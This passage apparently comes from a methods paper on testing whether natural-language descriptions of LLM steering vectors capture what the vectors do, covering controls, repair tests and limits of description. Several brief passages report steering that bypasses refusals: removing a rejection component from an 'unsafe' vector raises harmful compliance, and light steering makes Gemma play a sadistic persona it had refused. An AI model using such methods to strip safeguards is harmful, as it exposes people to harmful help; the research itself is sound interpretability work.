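The most direct way to test whether people understand a description is to have them use it to predict the steered model's behavior. A reader sees only the description and a question, then chooses which of two answers came from the steered model. The other answer can come from the baseline or, for a harder test, from the model steered with a different vector that has a similar effect. If readers do no better than chance with "lack" but do well with "brief", "lack" is a poor description for people, even if it works well as a prompt.

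Lek and colleagues used a model as the reader and made the task difficult on purpose. In one of their examples, the text says that Alice lent Bob a book, and a second text says that Bob lent Alice a book. The reader model has to say who lent the book, once with the explanation of the right text and once with the explanation of the other. Their score is

ln [P(correct answer | right explanation) / P(correct answer | other explanation)]

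An explanation that only says someone lent a book scores zero because it fits both texts equally well. A round-trip test could apply the same scoring method to descriptions of two similar vectors.

A model is not a safe substitute for human readers in a test of whether people would understand the text. "Lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini, so a model acting as the reader might correctly predict short answers from it even if people would not.

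For the same reason, giving the instruction to a different model only partly solves the problem. It can expose a text that works because of a quirk of one model, but "lack" would have passed this check with Gemini. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so a model from another company would be a stronger test. If the instruction fails there, the experimenter should also try a plain request, such as "Answer in one sentence", to check that the model can produce the behavior.

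Rewording an instruction can show whether it works through its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their explanations this way. An instruction to be "brief" should still work when the word is replaced with "concise" or translated into French. If "lack" shortens answers but "shortage" and "deficiency" don't, the effect depends on the particular word. Hewitt and colleagues did not report trying those two substitutes.

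None of these checks proves what the vector represents inside the model. To test this, researchers usually change an internal state and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement probably would not have produced that answer if the feature had not represented the state.

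For the vector that shortens answers, the experimenter could ask the steered model whether the user has time for a long explanation. If the vector represents the belief that the user is in a hurry, the model should tend to say no. The description "brief" does not predict that answer. But a yes wouldn't rule out the belief, because the model may not be able to report it.

A successful intervention can have more than one interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system message indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers would be penalized and steered the model with the resulting difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, which they take as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that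 the vector may have acted like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the internal state affects the choice, but they think it doesn't show whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output.

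## Which remaining differences show that the description missed something

Suppose the recovered description of a vector is "The answers are gloomy and evasive", and the plug-in instruction makes the model as gloomy and evasive as the vector does. The steered answers also tend to blame the user, though, and the prompted ones don't. When someone asks why their kitchen paint is peeling, the steered model adds that they probably skipped the primer. To conclude that the description missed something, the experimenter needs five premises:

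1. The difference is larger than the noise floor.
2. The plug-in instruction contained the whole description, and the model obeyed it.
3. The vector and the instruction acted at matched strengths.
4. The difference is not one that steering or prompting causes whatever the content.
5. The difference recurs on new questions.

The argument works by ruling out other explanations. If any premise is false, something other than the description could explain the difference, so each premise needs a control.

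### Chance, wording and strength

Resampling shows whether the difference is larger than the normal variation between samples. Suppose 31 of 100 steered answers blame the user, compared with 4 of 100 prompted ones. If a second sample of 100 steered answers contains 27 that blame the user, the two steered samples differ far less from each other than from the prompted one. If only 7 steered answers had blamed the user, compared with 4 prompted ones, two steered samples could easily have differed by as much.

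The prompted model may also have disobeyed a correct instruction, in the extreme case by refusing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to play a sadistic character. The unsteered model refused and called itself a harmless assistant, but with a little steering added to the same prompt, it played the part. If a vector made a model write like a sadist, a model prompted with that description might refuse every time. Its answers would then have almost nothing in common with the steered model's, even though the description was right.

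Paraphrasing the description tests whether its wording causes a remaining difference. If the prompted model doesn't blame the user under any of six paraphrases, the wording probably isn't why it differs from the steered model.

Extreme gloom could also cause the model to blame the user. A strength sweep can test this by comparing steered and prompted answers that are equally gloomy. If the blaming disappears there, the instruction may have been too weak, but if it remains, strength does not explain it.

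### Side effects of steering and prompting

Adding almost any vector disturbs the model somewhat, and almost any instruction changes how it answers. The experimenter can measure the side effects of steering by adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer. If the model then blames the user as often as it does with the real vector, the disturbance is causing the blame, not the real vector's content.

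A single random vector isn't enough as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo toward and away from story events labeled "social". A random vector, which should have been neutral, lowered the figure for such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 points at another. The real interventions still moved it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random vector. But a real effect of only 7 points would have been hard to distinguish from a side effect, and another random vector might have raised the figure.

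A random vector also matches the steering vector only in size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two controls. The first is a vector computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, which keeps the topics and format of the data but loses the contrast between the two groups. The second changes the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vector does, measured by KL divergence. In tests on seven behaviors and four models, the real vectors changed the intended behavior much more than any of these controls did.

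The corresponding control for prompting is an instruction based on a wrong description, such as one recovered from an unrelated vector. Suppose this instruction is "Answer cheerfully and mention the sea." If answers to both this instruction and the one being tested open with "Of course!", while baseline and steered answers don't, the opening comes from having an instruction at all. It isn't evidence that the tested description missed something.

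Testing a wrong description also shows how much of a match depends on the description's content. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a test where a judge picked a vector's concept from ten options. When they gave the judge texts written for a different vector, it picked the right concept 0 percent of the time for one group of vectors and 4 percent for the other, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. If wrong descriptions had done nearly as well as right ones, the high scores for the right ones would have meant little.

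### The known-instruction control

Some differences appear only when a vector and an instruction have the same content. For instance, Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts act unevenly across tokens. To measure how much this changes gloomy answers, the experimenter needs a vector whose correct description is known from the start, because random vectors and wrong descriptions can't be used to measure it.

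To estimate how closely any correct description can reproduce the effect of steering, the experimenter can test a vector built from a known instruction. They pick an instruction similar to the description being tested, such as "Answer sarcastically and skip the details", and build a vector from answers to it. They then compare answers steered with this vector to answers prompted with the instruction. Any difference that remains can't be due to an incomplete description, because the prompt is the same instruction used to build the vector.

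*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a suitable way to build the vector. It collected 500 answers from a Qwen model under prompts that call for a behavior, such as a preference for owls, and 500 under prompts that call for a contrasting one, such as a preference for eagles. A judge removed the answers that didn't follow their prompt, because they would have diluted the contrast. The paper then computed a difference-of-means vector from the rest.

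The control vector should move the model about as far from its baseline as the vector under test does, and the experimenter has to measure this on the outputs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no useful relationship, across 50 behaviors, between the distance from positive to negative activations and the trait scores that steering achieved.

Even in this control, the instruction may not describe the vector completely. The "evil" vector came from prompts to be evil, but it also seemed to have a lot to do with dread. If a sarcasm vector likewise includes something unplanned, the control distance will be too large, and the experimenter will excuse real omissions in the description under test. The experimenter should therefore check the control's steered answers for unexpected content before relying on the distance.

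The same vector can also test the describer. If the describer calls the vector "sarcastic" without mentioning the missing details, it may well leave out details of other vectors too.

### An unmentioned topic or attitude

The best evidence that the description missed something is a topic or attitude that recurs in the steered answers but is absent from the description. Steering with almost any vector can reduce fluency, but there is no obvious reason why steering in general would make a model blame its users.

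Such omissions are also likely because many vectors mix several concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues separated their medical vectors into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a short list of directions and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. In one layer of a Llama model, the parts were clinical treatment terms, references to research studies, immunology terms, and frequent use of the word "patients". An instruction to write about medicine would produce medical answers, but they might use the word "patients" far less often. Hiramatsu and colleagues also cite earlier cases of surprising mixtures. Steering with a "happiness" vector could make a model comply with harmful requests, and steering toward awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

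The parts of a vector can even work against each other. Hiramatsu and colleagues built an "unsafe" vector by subtracting activations on safe answers from activations on very harmful ones. One part of it turned out to stand for rejecting requests, for instance by calling them illegal. They removed this part and scored the models on a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means more harmful help:

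| Model and layer | No steering | "Unsafe" vector | "Unsafe" vector without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In three of the four cases, the full vector made the model no more harmful. A description based on the data behind the vector, such as "gives unsafe answers", would leave out the rejection part, which largely cancels the effect. At Llama's layer 23, removing that part made almost no difference, so rejection doesn't explain every failure of the vector.

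### A trait that appears on only some questions

Steering vectors often have uneven effects. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a Llama 2 chat model on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behavior. For each question, they checked whether the vector raised the score of the answer that fits the behavior relative to the other answer. They built vectors from seven types of training prompt, and depending on the type, the relative score moved the wrong way on 29 to 43 percent of questions. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across individual datasets. Many of these shifts may have been too small to change the model's answer, so users might see reversed effects less often than these figures suggest.

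Suppose a vector makes a model agree with the user more on 65 of 100 questions and less on the other 35. An instruction to agree would probably increase agreement on nearly all 100. The description "agrees with the user" would then fail on about a third of the questions, even if the experimenter adjusted the strength until the averages were equal.

Whether the description missed something depends on what the 35 questions that went the wrong way have in common. If they are all about politics, the description should have been "agrees with the user, except about politics". If they have nothing in common, no short description could predict them, and the most accurate one would only add that the effect is unreliable. Before looking for a pattern, the experimenter should steer on all the same questions again. If a different set goes the wrong way, the exceptions were mostly sampling noise.

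Braun and colleagues offer a reason why some vectors are erratic. When the activation differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions, steering worked better and fewer samples moved the wrong way. When the differences pointed in many directions, their average didn't represent any of them well. In a longer version of the study, Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviors. If a vector is erratic for this reason, mismatches on scattered questions are weak evidence that the describer overlooked something.

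If nearly every question moves the wrong way, the description may just be reversed. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* detected reversed directions by their effect on later attention heads. Flipping their signs improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Replacing "formal" with "casual" would similarly correct a reversed description.

Some exceptions appear only when the format of the questions changes. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether a behavior is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". To remove effects that adding any vector of the same length would have, they subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of that length.

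With the original letters, the vectors favored the intended answer by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. With the new letters, they still favored the old letter by 3.00, while their effect on the intended meaning was −0.33, so they were mostly promoting a letter. A component with only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length produced 96.3 percent of this letter effect, so a small part of a vector can account for most of what it does. The result differed on another dataset of social judgments, where the vectors' effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

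Describing such a vector as "judges behavior to be more acceptable" could have passed any number of tests with the original letters. New questions should therefore differ from the old ones in format as well as in subject.

### Weaker effects, garbled text and caveats

If the prompted answers show all the traits of the steered ones but less strongly, stronger wording in the prompt might be enough to make them match. The difference counts as an error in the description only if the description misstates how strong the traits are.

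Garbled text is very weak evidence that the description missed something, since steering often causes it. If the known-instruction control has as many broken sentences, the experimenter can attribute them to steering. The garbled text can still contain a clue. If a steered model writes "rain rain rain", the repetition may come from steering in general, but other vectors would probably not make it repeat that particular word, so the description may have left out a tendency to write about the weather.

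If the steered answers contain warnings that the prompted answers lack, the vector may have a part that the description missed, like the rejections in the "unsafe" vector. Caveats in the prompted answers, such as a mention of the instruction or a remark that things aren't really so bad, are not evidence about the vector.

### The repair test

A more direct way to show that the description missed something is to add the remaining difference to it, rewrite the plug-in instruction to match, and repeat the round trip on new questions. For the gloom vector, the instruction becomes "Answer gloomily and evasively, and blame the user for the problem." If the prompted answers are then clearly closer to the steered ones, the original description lacked something that the addition supplies.

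The questions have to be new because the experimenter found the difference by reading answers to the old ones. A change can look better on the data used to choose it than on new data, as Raj's experiments illustrate. Raj chose a steering strength for each behavior using one set of data, then tested the same strength on another. The gains in the intended behavior carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But the vectors also could not lower the model's accuracy by more than 1 percentage point on any of three general benchmarks, and only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings met both requirements on the new data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7 percent did.

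Researchers already use similar loops to explain features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to certain kinds of text. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model writes texts to test an explanation, then uses the results to accept, reject or refine it. For example, it might refine "technical terms" to "technical discussions in formal contexts". *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a loop that tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. The loop keeps several competing explanations and reports all of them if different ones do equally well.

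These loops measure activations, but a repair test for behavior can also use matched negative cases. The steered model may blame users when they ask about peeling paint but not when they ask about the boiling point of water. If the repaired instruction makes the model blame users on both questions, it has fixed one difference and created another. The new questions should include some where the steered model blames the user and some where it doesn't.

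A longer instruction might also match the steered answers better for reasons unrelated to what was missing. To check this, the experimenter can add a clause of similar length that names something the steered answers don't do, such as "and compliment the user's taste". The clause that names the missing behavior should improve the match much more than this one does.

Sometimes the best way to fix the description is to delete part of it. If it says that the answers complain about the weather, but only the prompted answers do so, removing that claim should bring the prompted and steered answers closer together.

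The added words may name something that only accompanies the real difference. Šekrst and Geld raise this problem about an internal state that a natural language autoencoder described as the model's belief that it was being tested. The state differed between tests and ordinary use, but so does the formatting of the prompts, which the state could represent instead. Similarly, adding "blames the user" might repair a description because the steered model assumes that every problem has a culprit. A question about damage that the user's neighbor caused would help distinguish this assumption from a tendency to blame the user.

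Once the experimenter has used a set of questions to repair the description, those questions can no longer test it fairly. The experimenter should decide on the number of repair rounds beforehand and keep one set of questions unread for testing the final description.

### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. Each distance measures how far a set of prompted answers is from the corresponding steered answers, with 0 meaning the two distributions are equal. The first row uses the baseline answers, which had no instruction. For the gloom vector, the distance between two samples of steered answers is 0.03.

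| Answers compared with the steered ones | Distance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 |
| Wrong description: "cheerful, mentions the sea" | 0.88 |
| Recovered description: "gloomy and evasive" | 0.40 |
| Repaired description: "gloomy, evasive and blames the user" | 0.22 |
| Known-instruction control, made on a sarcasm vector | 0.15 |

The wrong description reduces the distance by only 0.02, so adding an instruction has little effect by itself. The recovered description reduces it by 0.50. The remaining distance of 0.40 is far above the noise floor, so it reflects a real difference.

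Not all of that 0.40 counts against the description. In the control, even the correct instruction left a distance of 0.15. The excess is

0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25

Adding "blames the user" lowers the distance from 0.40 to 0.22. This removes 0.18 of the excess, or 72 percent, and leaves 0.07. These subtractions are only a summary and don't prove that blame made up 72 percent of what was missing.

The 0.15 is only an estimate of how close a prompt could come to the gloom vector, because it was measured on the sarcasm vector. Sarcasm may be easier to request than gloom, or the sarcasm vector may damage the text less. The sarcasm vector also came from answers to an instruction, so an instruction may reproduce its effect more easily. If the true limit for the gloom vector is 0.22, the repaired description is already as good as any prompt can be. If the limit is 0.08, a distance of 0.14 remains unexplained.

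More controls would show how much the estimate varies. Suppose four other known-instruction vectors give distances of 0.08, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.24. Together with the first, they average about 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The recovered description, at 0.40, is far outside this range. The repaired description, at 0.22, is inside it, so the 0.07 by which it still exceeds the average is weak evidence that anything is missing.

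The improvement of 0.18 doesn't depend on the control, because the original and repaired descriptions were compared with the same vector. If the improvement also appears on the final set of questions and the false repair doesn't produce it, the experimenter can be fairly confident that the original description missed something, but much less confident that the repaired description is complete.

### From a failed repair to "no words would do"

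If the distance stays at 0.22 after several more repairs, that doesn't prove the remaining difference is impossible to put into words. The experimenter may have named the difference wrongly, or the new clauses may have had no effect on the model. There may also be nothing left to describe, if 0.22 is the limit for this vector.

"No words would do" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no true and readable description reproduces the behavior, or that no text of any kind does. Akar's unreadable strings showed that readable text can fail without all text failing.

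The theorem by Mishra and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because it rules out only exact matches between activations. To show that no text reproduces the *behavior*, someone would have to decide how small a distance counts as a match, then prove that every possible prompt is farther away than that, without being able to try them all.

A thorough search could at least make the claim more plausible. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen set of next-token probabilities. Their program changed one token at a time, using the gradient of the KL divergence to estimate which replacement would help most. Like Akar, they also optimized input vectors that need not match real tokens. The result could depend heavily on the random starting point, so they tried several and kept the best result.

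The free input vectors generally came closer than real tokens, but even they could not reach some targets. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easier to reach than those in between, and targets that a language model had produced were easier than random ones. A steered model is still a language model, so its probabilities may be among the easier targets. But Wang and colleagues didn't test steered models, and they tried to match only one next-token distribution at a time, whereas a round trip needs one prompt that works for whole answers to many questions.

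Free input vectors include real tokens as special cases, so if the best five vectors can't reproduce the behavior, no five tokens can. But it's hard to know whether a gradient search has found the best five, because it can stop at a solution that is only better than its close neighbors. A longer prompt might also succeed even if no five tokens can.

The search also needs a positive control, such as the sarcasm vector, for which an instruction with a distance of 0.15 is known to exist. If the search can't find a text about that good, its failure on the gloom vector is very weak evidence of a real limit. If it succeeds on several such vectors but fails on the gloom vector from many starting points, the evidence is stronger, though still not proof.

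A claim about readable descriptions would need attempts by several describers, both people and models. De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out that an example can show a concept the describer has no words for, which a description can't do. If a prompt with a few steered answers as examples reproduces the behavior and none of the descriptions does, the missing part may be hard to put into words.

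Even then, the right words may exist but the model may be unable to act on them. Hewitt and colleagues trained one neologism for answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable. Giving the model examples generally failed to produce such answers. The behavior can be described clearly in one sentence, but a small model can't easily work out what a stronger one would find probable. An experimenter whose searches all fail can report how they searched and that nothing they tried came closer than 0.22.
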